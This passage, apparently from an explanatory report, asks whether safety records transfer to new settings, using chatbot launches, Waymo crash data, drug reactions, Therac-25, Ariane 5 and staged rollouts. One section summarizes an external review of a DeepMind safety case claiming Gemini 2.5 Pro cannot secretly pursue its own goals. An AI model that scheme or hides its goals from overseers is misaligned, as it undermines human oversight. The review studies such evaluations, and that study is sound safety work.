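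Both methods assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they did not study shifts in the distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt and that people may put models to new uses. A line fitted to requests from the old market can forecast failures in more requests from that market, but the riskiest requests in the new market may lie on a different line.

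New users' wording could change the rate of harmful answers, just as formatting changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer less than once in a million attempts. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, which asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently", it gave a harmful answer 19% of the time.

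Angell and colleagues then predicted the worst case among unseen requests well. But they had split the rewordings at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it, so nearly every request in the second set closely resembled requests in the first. To simulate a change of users, they would have had to hold back whole topics or writing styles from the forecast.

The chatbot company could apply the idea of repeated answers to its own record by having the chatbot reply 1,000 times to each of its thousand Swahili conversations. Suppose all million replies are harmless. As with repeat users, how much this adds depends on how the fault occurs. If it occurs once in a thousand replies in the conversations that can trigger it, the replays provide as much evidence as about 632,000 separate conversations, and the upper bound falls from 3,000 per million to about 5. If it occurs every time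 but only in a certain kind of conversation, the other 999 replies to each conversation add nothing, and the bound stays at 3,000. In that case, only more conversations with people like those in the new market can lower it.

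## What do robotaxis show about moving to a new city?

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in the United States. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, and then Austin and Atlanta. Its record is unusually good evidence about moving to a new city because it publishes how far its cars drive in each city with nobody at the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires Waymo and other robotaxi companies to report crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. But the other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

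### Nearly 275 million miles

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in these five cities by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles given in Kalra and Paddock (2016), a study from the American research organisation RAND. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the US traffic death rate at the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles.

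Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, however. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such cases, says a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, including an empty Waymo at a red light. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a second case, from September 2025, in which a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another vehicle, and the rider died in hospital.

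Other people seem to have caused both crashes, but the human rate includes every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must include these two. With two fatal crashes in the record, Waymo would need about 578 million miles to support the same claim. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

### One average, four cities

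Cities can be compared on more common types of crash. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. The cars drove about 50 million miles and had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same areas, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

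| City | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes human drivers would have had | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | 76% lower | 66 to 84% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | 71% lower | 37 to 89% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | 35% lower | 4 to 58% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.9 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

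Teoh and colleagues give no intervals for individual cities. The intervals in the table come from a standard calculation that uses their counts and treats the human rates as exact. In Austin, the robotaxis had two crashes, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers, which is practically no evidence either way.

The gap between Waymo's crash reductions in Phoenix and San Francisco, relative to human drivers, is too large to be chance. With the 76% reduction it had in Phoenix, Waymo would have had about nine crashes in San Francisco instead of 25. Its own crash rate differed much less between the cities, at 1.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.56 in San Francisco, and chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in five. Most of the gap comes from the human drivers, who had 4.63 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.40 in San Francisco.

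### Why the cities are hard to compare

Some of the difference in human drivers' crash rates between cities comes from reporting rules. Arizona requires a police report for damage above $300, and California and Texas for damage above $1,000, so some minor crashes that count against human drivers in Phoenix would not count in San Francisco. Drivers also do not always follow these rules. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers leave more than half of all crashes unreported, and about a third of those with injuries.

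Waymo, by contrast, had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight. The researchers therefore read the reports of 736 crashes from all robotaxi companies and judged which ones an ordinary driver might have reported. They kept 22% overall, but 33% in Phoenix and 13% in Los Angeles. These judgements are subjective, though the researchers tried to be strict with the robotaxis by keeping doubtful cases.

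People are more likely to report crashes that injure someone, and the cities look much more alike if we count only those. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 78% lower in Los Angeles and 75% lower in San Francisco, though these figures are based on only 14 crashes. The weak result in San Francisco therefore comes from minor crashes, which human drivers there have or report about half as often per mile as in Los Angeles.

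The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed within the city. Waymo's own comparison uses the counties where it operates and weights the human crash rates by where its cars drive, the same standardization demographers use. It also adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. The results cover crashes with any injury on ordinary streets up to June 2026.

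| City | Waymo's miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |

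San Francisco has moved from one of the worst results to the best. Waymo's injury rate for human drivers in the city is more than five times the one Teoh and colleagues used. The estimate for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, which is the whole difference between the two sources in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The rest probably comes mainly from comparing Waymo with drivers on dense city streets instead of drivers all around the bay. Waymo's comparison seems better matched, so the 35% probably understates its advantage in San Francisco. But Waymo chose its own benchmark, which warrants some suspicion when the choice changes the result this much.

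Both comparisons also pool every software version that Waymo has used. In the data that Teoh and colleagues analysed, the overall crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, so a city that Waymo entered late had the benefit of later software. Waymo says that dividing its miles more finely would leave too few for a reliable comparison.

Small samples can also produce impressive percentages. Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, which means none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none 15% of the time by chance.

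### Forecasting a sixth city

In all five cities, Waymo's cars had 65 to 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If a sixth city is like another draw from the same pool, and the logarithms of the ratios between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for that city runs from 7% to 96% fewer injury crashes. Waymo could be fairly confident of doing better than human drivers there, but it would know very little about how much better.

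Waymo's own crash rate is easier to forecast. The same calculation gives between 0.34 and 1.3 injury crashes per million miles in a sixth city, and the top of that range is below the lowest human rate in the table. Using the Phoenix rate as the forecast for every city would have been wrong by a factor of about 1.5 at most, while using the Phoenix percentage would have been wrong by a factor of almost three in San Francisco.

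These are forecasts, unlike the worst-case guarantees that conservative Bayesian inference gave for a car moving from winter to summer. They assume that the sixth city resembles the first five, which Waymo didn't pick at random. None of the five gets much snow, for example, so miles driven in Phoenix and Atlanta provide little evidence about how safely the cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter. Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not apply to places Waymo enters later.

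### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The safety data that Waymo (2025) released on 16 September 2025 included no reported crashes in Atlanta, although the mileage there was too small for a comparison. Six days later, one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off.

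The regulator learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By early December, the Austin school district had counted 20 similar violations since the start of the school year (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

Waymo had written a software correction, and installed it on all its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, the Austin school district complained that five violations had occurred since Waymo's 5 November letter, and demanded that the cars stay off the road at the start and end of the school day. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the new software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported on 5 December that Waymo would issue a recall but wouldn't suspend service,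 because it believed the correction was sufficient. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. No collisions had occurred.

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. Atlanta's public schools recorded six.

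On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether Waymo's correction for school bus violations was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

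A majority of incidents after the correction doesn't prove that it failed, because the cars have driven much further since. Judging by Waymo's published totals, they covered roughly 30 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and about 120 million more by the end of June. Even a correction that prevented three-quarters of the violations per mile would leave about as many after it as before, though school holidays complicate the comparison. The later incidents do show that the problem wasn't solved in November 2025, although Waymo believed it was when it announced the recall. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. Waymo's reply concerns citations, and a car can pass a school bus illegally without getting one.

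### Was the failure new to Atlanta and Austin?

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the failures to a software change, although the timing suggests that the cars encountered something in Atlanta and Austin that they hadn't encountered in Phoenix. The software had long included a rule to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on.

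If that is right, the fault appeared everywhere at once, including in every car in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The 100 million miles Waymo had driven by July 2025 provide no evidence about it, because the cars were running older software. The move to new cities would then have had little to do with the fault. The wrong answer from Michigan in January also had a separate cause, which could have arisen in any city.

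When NHTSA opened its investigation, however, it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far the cars had driven. Waymo says it identified the behaviour after noticing that its cars were passing school buses more often, which suggests that they had sometimes done so before, perhaps for other reasons.

People in Austin and Atlanta may also have been better placed to notice the failure. The Austin bus in the January incident had stop-arm cameras that record vehicles passing illegally. A school district without such cameras depends on a bus driver or bystander to report violations, so it will detect a smaller share of them. The public counts come from the two districts and don't show whether the failure was rarer elsewhere.

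### What an average can't reveal

Austin has the lowest injury crash rate of Waymo's five cities and the most school bus violations on public record. The violations didn't affect the crash rate because the cars passed the buses without hitting anyone. Even if one violation in a thousand had injured a child, Austin's 24 would have added an expected 0.024 injury crashes to the roughly 11 Waymo had there. Comparing crash rates could not detect a change that small, but parents would reasonably object to cars that illegally pass their children's bus.

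Human drivers do this too. Five passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January. But unlike one driver's lapse, a fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars on the same morning.

Reading the individual crash reports would not have revealed the school bus problem either. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious, typically stopping in a bad place. A routing error sent one car that wasn't approved for freeways onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Someone who knew only these reports would have expected Waymo's cars to wait too long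 behind a school bus rather than drive past it.

In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported another recall, after several Waymos had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Two days later, Waymo (2026) published its first analysis to include Atlanta. It found that Waymos had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers across the five cities.

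## How do medicine and safety engineering decide whether a record counts elsewhere?

Drug and railway regulators were judging safety records from other countries long before robotaxis and chatbots existed. They may have to decide whether a drug that has harmed almost nobody in Europe is safe to sell in Taiwan, or whether a locomotive that has run safely in one country can run safely in another. Medicine and safety engineering both have rules for such cases, and good records have misled people in both fields.

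### Carbamazepine and a gene variant

Doctors have prescribed carbamazepine for epilepsy since the 1960s. In rare cases it causes Stevens-Johnson syndrome or a more severe form, toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin detach and more than 30% of patients die. About one in 20,000 Europeans and one in 400 Han Chinese who take the drug have these reactions, according to a British guideline by Galloway, Dello Russo and colleagues (2026), *HLA genotype testing for carbamazepine, oxcarbazepine and eslicarbazepine*.

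If 10,000 Europeans took the drug, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them had a reaction. With no reactions, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 300 per million, but the rate among Han Chinese is 2,500 per million.

Chung, Hung and Hong (2004), in *A marker for Stevens–Johnson syndrome*, traced the reaction in Han Chinese to a variant of an immune system gene, HLA-B\*15:02. All 44 patients with the reaction carried it, compared with 3% of 101 patients who had taken the drug safely for at least three months, according to the database entry *Stevens-Johnson Syndrome, Susceptibility to, Included*.

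In the weighted sum, carriers and non-carriers are two classes. If nearly all the Han Chinese cases occur among carriers, who make up about 8% of that population, roughly 3% of carriers react to the drug. Galloway and colleagues assume that the few Europeans who carry the variant face the same risk. On that assumption, the rate within each class stays much the same across populations, while the share of carriers changes. Ancestry is only a rough guide to that share. The variant is rare in Japan, for example, so a good safety record there would have been little help in predicting the drug's safety in Taiwan.

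The drug can also cause a different severe reaction, a rash with inflammation of the internal organs. This reaction affects about one in 2,000 patients among both Chinese and Europeans, so the European record would have predicted the Chinese rate well. How well a record predicts safety in another group can therefore depend on the kind of harm.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2011), in *Carbamazepine-induced toxic effects and HLA-B\*1502 screening in Taiwan*, tested 4,877 people for the HLA-B\*1502 variant and advised only non-carriers to take carbamazepine. At the historical rate, about ten of the patients would have developed the skin reaction, but none did. Because about 4,120 non-carriers took the drug, the upper bound on their rate is about 730 per million, which is 15 times the European rate. The study therefore shows that screening removed most of the risk, but not that Taiwanese non-carriers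 are as safe as Europeans.

Singapore's regulator wanted local evidence before it relied on the test. It found the variant in all 13 local patients with the reaction and in 3 of 26 who had tolerated the drug. In April 2013 it made testing standard for new patients of Asian ancestry, and reported cases fell from 50 in the previous five years to 4 in the next five, according to Sung, Tan and colleagues (2020) in *Usage Pattern of Carbamazepine and Associated Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions in Singapore*.

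In Hong Kong, screening reduced the carbamazepine cases to zero, but cases caused by another epilepsy drug, phenytoin, rose, and the total for all epilepsy drugs did not fall significantly. Doctors had probably switched people with the variant to phenytoin, which is also riskier for them. Singapore had warned doctors about both drugs.

The British guideline now recommends testing every new patient, whatever their ancestry, partly because people may not know or mention it. The guideline also covers two other variants, one of which raises the risk of severe reactions in Europeans.

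### Clozapine in Finland

Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause agranulocytosis, a near-total loss of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. In 1975, Finnish authorities described eight cases among about 2,000 patients, or 0.4%. The estimate for other countries was 0.027%, according to *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis* (Taylor, Vallianatou and colleagues, 2022). A fuller count found ten cases among about 3,000 Finnish patients, seven of them fatal. The drug disappeared from many markets and later returned with compulsory blood tests.

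The severe blood disorder seemed to be a local problem in Finland. All the cases came from seven hospitals in the south-west, although hospitals across the country used the drug about equally. Investigators studied six generations of the patients' families and found no evidence of a genetic cause.

Later figures suggest that the low rate reported outside Finland was the unusual one. The review *Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis* reports rates of 0.8% in an American study, 0.7% in Italy, 0.21% in China and 0.4% across 36 studies with more than 260,000 patients. If the true rate outside Finland was already about 0.4% in 1975, doctors there recognised or reported only about one case in fifteen, and their better safety record was mostly due to missed or unreported cases.

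Frequent blood tests can also inflate the number of cases, because they pick up brief, harmless dips. Taylor and colleagues found 23 recorded episodes among roughly 3,500 patients who started clozapine in one London mental health service, and judged only nine to be life-threatening. Those nine still give a rate of 0.26%, almost ten times the old estimate for countries other than Finland.

The limits at which British doctors must stop clozapine come from the blood counts of white Europeans. Silva, Legge and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias*, explain that up to 80% of Black African and Caribbean people in Britain have a genotype that can lower the count without making infections more likely. Doctors who don't recognise this may withhold the best available treatment from people whose low counts are harmless. In a review of 18 Black patients barred from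 clozapine, eight had naturally low counts, and none of those eight would have been barred under limits adjusted for this. A company that uses an English-trained classifier to count incidents in another language could make the same mistake.

### What a bridging study adds

Drug makers would like to avoid repeating every trial in every country. In 1998, regulators and companies from the European Union, the United States and Japan agreed on a guideline called ICH E5, which the US Food and Drug Administration published as *E5 Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data*. Under the guideline, a regulator first checks whether the foreign trials meet its own standards, then considers whether the drug is likely to act differently in its own population. "Ethnic factors" include genes and body weight, but also diet, smoking and the way doctors practise.

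A drug is more likely to be sensitive to such factors if the gap between an effective dose and a harmful one is small, or if the body relies on a single enzyme to break it down and people differ in how well that enzyme works. The same is true if people are likely to misuse the drug or often take it with other medicines. A cream that hardly enters the bloodstream is less likely to be sensitive.

If doubts remain, the maker runs a bridging study, which Hsiao, Tsou and colleagues describe as a supplementary study in the new region that allows the regulator to extrapolate the foreign data to its own population. A drug that isn't sensitive may need no bridging study. For a sensitive drug of a familiar type, in a region with similar medical practice, a short study of how patients respond to different doses may be enough. If doctors in the new region practise differently or don't know that type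 of drug, the regulator may want a full controlled trial.

The guideline is weaker on rare harms. It suggests about 300 patients for detecting serious reactions that affect about 1% of people, which agrees with the rule of three. But a study of 300 Han Chinese patients on carbamazepine would have had a 47% chance of having no case of the skin reaction. The list of warning signs would not have helped much either. Carbamazepine has several, but they mostly concern how much of a drug reaches the body's tissues, and this reaction has no simple relationship with dose.

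### Software that lost its protection

The Therac-20 was a radiotherapy machine whose software had a fault that harmed nobody. If an operator edited the treatment settings in certain ways, the machine could end up with settings that didn't match, but separate hardware circuits then blew a fuse and shut it down. Its successor, the Therac-25, reused some of the software but had no such circuits. In 1986 the same fault gave two patients fatal overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas.

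*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how a physicist in Chicago found the same fault in an older machine, the Therac-20. His machine blew fuses up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, then worked properly for months. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. In Tyler, by contrast, the Therac-25 had treated more than 500 patients over two years before an experienced operator, who had become very fast at correcting her entries, triggered the fault.

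Each blown fuse in Chicago was evidence that the software could fail dangerously, but it would not have appeared in a list of injured patients. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out software errors, partly because the software had been extensively tested and used in the field.

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, in June 1996. Its engineers had reused the software that tracked the motion of Ariane 4. One calculation stored a number related to horizontal speed in a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. The number never exceeded that limit on Ariane 4, so the engineers had left out a check to save computing capacity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, and the number became too large. The main unit and its backup ran the same software, so both shut down.

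The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff. The engineers had apparently kept it because they didn't want to change software that had worked well. A ground test of the unit using the new rocket's planned flight path would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one.

### Proven in use

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, lets engineers reuse a component as "proven in use" if they can show from its operating history that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. The history must come from the same configuration of the component, under conditions identical or sufficiently close to the new ones. Engineers must analyse and test the effects of any difference.

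An annex to the standard describes how to make the argument statistically. For the second-highest of the standard's four safety levels, a continuously running function must fail less than once in ten million hours. Showing this by the rule of three takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years of operation spread over many copies. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, repeats his demand for identical conditions, which is stricter than the standard's rule for reuse.

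One of his examples shows how hard it is to know which conditions matter. A developer had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that its software had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Any clean record the software had until then came from places with a working GPS signal, a condition the developer would not have listed.

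### Railways check the differences

Railway engineers use a more practical method, called cross-acceptance, when a system approved in one country will be used in another. Under a 2007 guide from CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, they start from the safety case that the first country approved. They then list how the new country differs, assess the risks that each difference creates, and show that any modifications control those risks. They don't have to prove the rest of the safety case again.

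Many railways detect trains by sending a current through the rails. Electric locomotives also return current through the rails, and their power electronics add other frequencies to it. A locomotive can run safely for years in a country whose detectors ignore those frequencies, but in a country with different detectors, the same current might make an occupied track appear empty. The second country therefore has to check for electrical interference, but it can accept the existing crash tests of the driver's cab.

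Cross-acceptance fails if somebody leaves a difference between the old and new settings off the list. The Ariane engineers knew that the new rocket would fly differently, but the requirements for the reused unit didn't include the new flight path.

### Why was the old record clean?

In each of these cases, the old record was clean for a reason that people could have identified and checked for in the new setting. Few European patients carried the gene variant, the Therac-20 had fuses, and Ariane 4 gained speed slowly. Testing such a cause directly usually takes far less evidence than building a new record.

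The chatbot company could do the same. Suppose an output filter blocked 400 dangerous answers during the million clean conversations. Then the filter, like the fuses, kept the record clean, and the company needs to know whether it works in Swahili. The company could have Swahili speakers write 300 dangerous answers and run them through the filter. If the filter blocks all 300, it misses at most 1% of such answers. If the model also writes dangerous answers as often in Swahili as in English, at most about 4 conversations per million would end in an incident.

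The company doesn't even need to assume how often the model writes dangerous answers. If the filter blocked nothing in the thousand old Swahili conversations, the model writes a dangerous answer in at most about 3,000 conversations per million. The filter would let through at most 1% of those answers, so a dangerous answer would get through in at most about 30 conversations per million, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. Without the filter test, the limit for Swahili conversations was 3,000 per million. This hundredfold improvement depends on the 300 invented answers being as easy to block as the ones the model would write, and on the Swahili speakers in the old record being like the new ones.

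If the filter blocks only half of the invented answers, and the model writes dangerous ones as often as it does in English, the company should expect about 200 incidents per million. It would have learned this from 300 answers before launch.

The cause is much easier to name after something has gone wrong. Doctors had used carbamazepine for about four decades before anyone found the gene variant. The developer with the GPS problem had looked for the right cause but missed it. A company that tests its filter in Swahili may overlook something else that protected its earlier users, such as relatives who noticed when a conversation had upset them.

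### How far the comparison holds for chatbots

This method is harder to apply to language models. Lee and colleagues point out that older safety cases often trace a system's behaviour to particular components, which engineers can't do with a language model, and that people discover some of a model's abilities only after its release. Clozapine is a better comparison than carbamazepine because, after fifty years, researchers still don't understand the blood disorder it can cause well enough to predict who will get it. The genetic risk factors they have found don't generalise across ethnic groups.

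Doctors therefore test the blood of everyone who takes clozapine. In Britain they test weekly for the first 18 weeks, when more than 80% of cases occur. About one user in 8,000 now dies of the disorder. A chatbot company can likewise watch all its new users closely, but it has less reason to expect most incidents to come early.

Chatbots also change much more often than drugs. A carbamazepine tablet contains the same molecule as it did in the 1960s, so evidence about it keeps accumulating. Lee and colleagues note that a company that builds its product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes and may get no notice.

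Chatbots are easier to test in one respect, because a company can send 10,000 Swahili prompts to its model overnight without harming anyone. A drug maker can't give a suspect drug to 10,000 Taiwanese patients to find out whether it harms them. Judging the chatbot's answers takes longer than collecting them, but a bridging study for a new language still costs much less than one for a drug.

### Changes of scope in AI rules and safety cases

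Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, must have a system assessed again after a substantial modification, though this rule doesn't apply yet. A change to the intended purpose counts as a substantial modification if the first assessment didn't cover it. When preparing training and test data, providers must also take account of the place and the kind of behaviour the system is intended for. A provider that described the purpose broadly from the start could probably add a country without a new assessment, and most general chatbots aren't in the high-risk category.

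Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models describe the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. They also agree to update their report if a material change in how people use the model undermines that justification.

Under American law, the drug regulator can approve planned changes to medical AI in advance, together with the tests that each new version must pass. The maker can then update its software without a new application each time, as long as it stays within the plan.

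The most detailed proposals for AI safety cases come from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on a case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, when deployed inside the company, could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one.

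They found that the case did not define "internal deployment". The term might cover only Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the necessary skills on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in deployment.

Barrett and colleagues also argue that evidence about one version of a model guarantees nothing about the next. They cite the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update in July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers even though its product had passed earlier checks. Evidence from an old version can still count for something if the company responsible can defend the claim that the new version is no worse.

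They want every safety case to name "re-evaluation triggers", events after which the developer must reassess the case. Their examples are model updates, sudden gains in ability, new information about threats and changes in the scope of deployment. They also want the case to state which model version and setting it covers, and the level of ability beyond which it no longer applies.

Google DeepMind's case covered "immediate successors" of the model within four months, a limit that was not based on anything measurable. The company also suggested that the analysis could extend beyond internal use, but did not examine how the public differs from its staff. The reviewers' proposal would require a new assessment if the company opened the model to the public, even within the four months and with the model unchanged.

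## How should a rollout to new users be staged?

Before the company opens its chatbot to a new market, it can replay old traffic or run something like a bridging study. Neither is likely to supply the hundreds of thousands of conversations with new users needed to find a rare failure. To get those, the company has to give some new users access. It can do this through a *staged rollout*, a release to successively larger or different groups, with a decision after each group to continue or stop.

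### How large does a stage have to be?

The rule of three also gives the size a stage needs, which is about 3/(q × d) conversations for a 95% chance of recording at least one incident, where q is the failure rate and d is the detection rate.

| Failure rate | Conversations needed if monitoring catches every incident | Conversations needed if it catches one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
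| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 15 million |

All these conversations have to come from the target population.

Poor detection also means that more people are harmed before the company notices. If monitoring catches a fraction d of incidents and the company stops the rollout at the first one recorded, an average of 1/d incidents will have happened by then, whatever the failure rate. That is one incident if monitoring catches everything and five if it catches a fifth. Smaller stages don't change this average, but they limit how many more incidents happen after the first recorded one, before the company acts.

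*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) starts from the harm a company is willing to accept. The company sets a limit on total harm and a small probability of exceeding it, then divides that probability among the stages. A 5% risk over five stages allows about 1% for each. Each stage is then as large as its share of the risk allows, given the results of earlier stages. The basic method assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve, which suits ordinary business measures better than a handful of rare incidents. A cruder version works for the Swahili launch. The old record is consistent with up to 2,700 incidents per million conversations there, so a first stage of 1,000 conversations should cause no more than about three.

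### Whom to include, and who is watching

Software companies usually pick the users for each stage at random from all their customers. This is sensible for an update, because the users in each stage are then a fair sample of those who get it next. New users may differ from existing ones in several ways, and it helps to introduce those differences one at a time. The chatbot company could begin with Swahili-speaking adults in private chats, add teenagers later and allow public posts last. If incidents start when public posts do, the company will know where to look for the cause, which Microsoft didn't know after Tay.

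A large stage can still contain few conversations of a rare kind. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate how many tests to add. In their example, the upper bound grew about 40-fold when the class with only six of the 3,000 tests became ten percentage points more common. With 300 extra tests in that class, the worst growth is 2.3-fold, and it comes from the next smallest class, which could rise from 7.8% to 17.8% of use. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes, which raises the total from 3,000 to 4,500, prevents any growth as long as no class gains more than ten points.

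The number of extra trials needed is the total number of trials multiplied by the largest plausible rise in the class's share. Suppose the company plans a stage of 100,000 conversations and expects 1.8% of them to be about a personal crisis in Swahili, but thinks the true share could be as high as 5%. It then needs 3,200 extra crisis conversations. It can't reasonably recruit people in crisis, but Swahili-speaking counsellors could write realistic messages for the chatbot to answer before the launch. These count as trials only to the extent that they resemble what people in crisis really type.

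The company should have local reviewers and a complaint channel working before the first user arrives. Raising the detection rate from 20% to 80% cuts the size of the stage needed to find a 1-in-100,000 failure from 1.5 million conversations to 375,000, and improving detection is probably cheaper than finding another million users. The company can test the reviewers by adding invented incidents to the logs, and the complaint channel by submitting test complaints.

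Reviewers have two jobs that are easy to confuse, finding unexpected failures and measuring how often failures occur. *MATRI* (2026) describes a multilingual assistant for maternal health whose reviewers check live conversations every week for missed emergencies, needless alarms and calculation errors. They filter the conversations and remove duplicates first, and they have changed the procedure as new problems appeared. This is a good way to find unexpected failures, but it can't produce a failure rate, and the paper doesn't use it for that. To measure the rate, the company also needs a random sample of conversations that reviewers judge by the same rules throughout.

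### When to stop and when to go on

People who run a launch check the numbers every day, but ordinary statistical tests are designed to be used only once. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once has about a 19% chance when used ten times, at even intervals, as the data grow. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how developers at Netflix repeatedly checked ordinary tests during "canary" releases, which expose new software to a small share of users first. Lindon and colleagues replaced those tests with sequential ones, which keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often anyone looks. The new tests also compare more than averages, because the average wait for a film to start can stay the same while a few viewers wait far longer.

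In a safety rollout, a false all-clear is worse than a false alarm. Suppose the company requires 300,000 clean conversations and restarts the count after every incident. A chatbot that fails on average once in 100,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, so it will probably pass within fourteen attempts. Littlewood and Wright (1997) noticed this problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, while discussing tests of a nuclear protection system. They calculated that 4,602 clean demands (calls for the system to act) give 99% confidence that such a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. They would require 6,635 demands in total if there were one failure, and 8,402 if there were two. If the system failed on the 1,000th demand, it would need another 5,635 clean demands after repair, more than the original test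 required.

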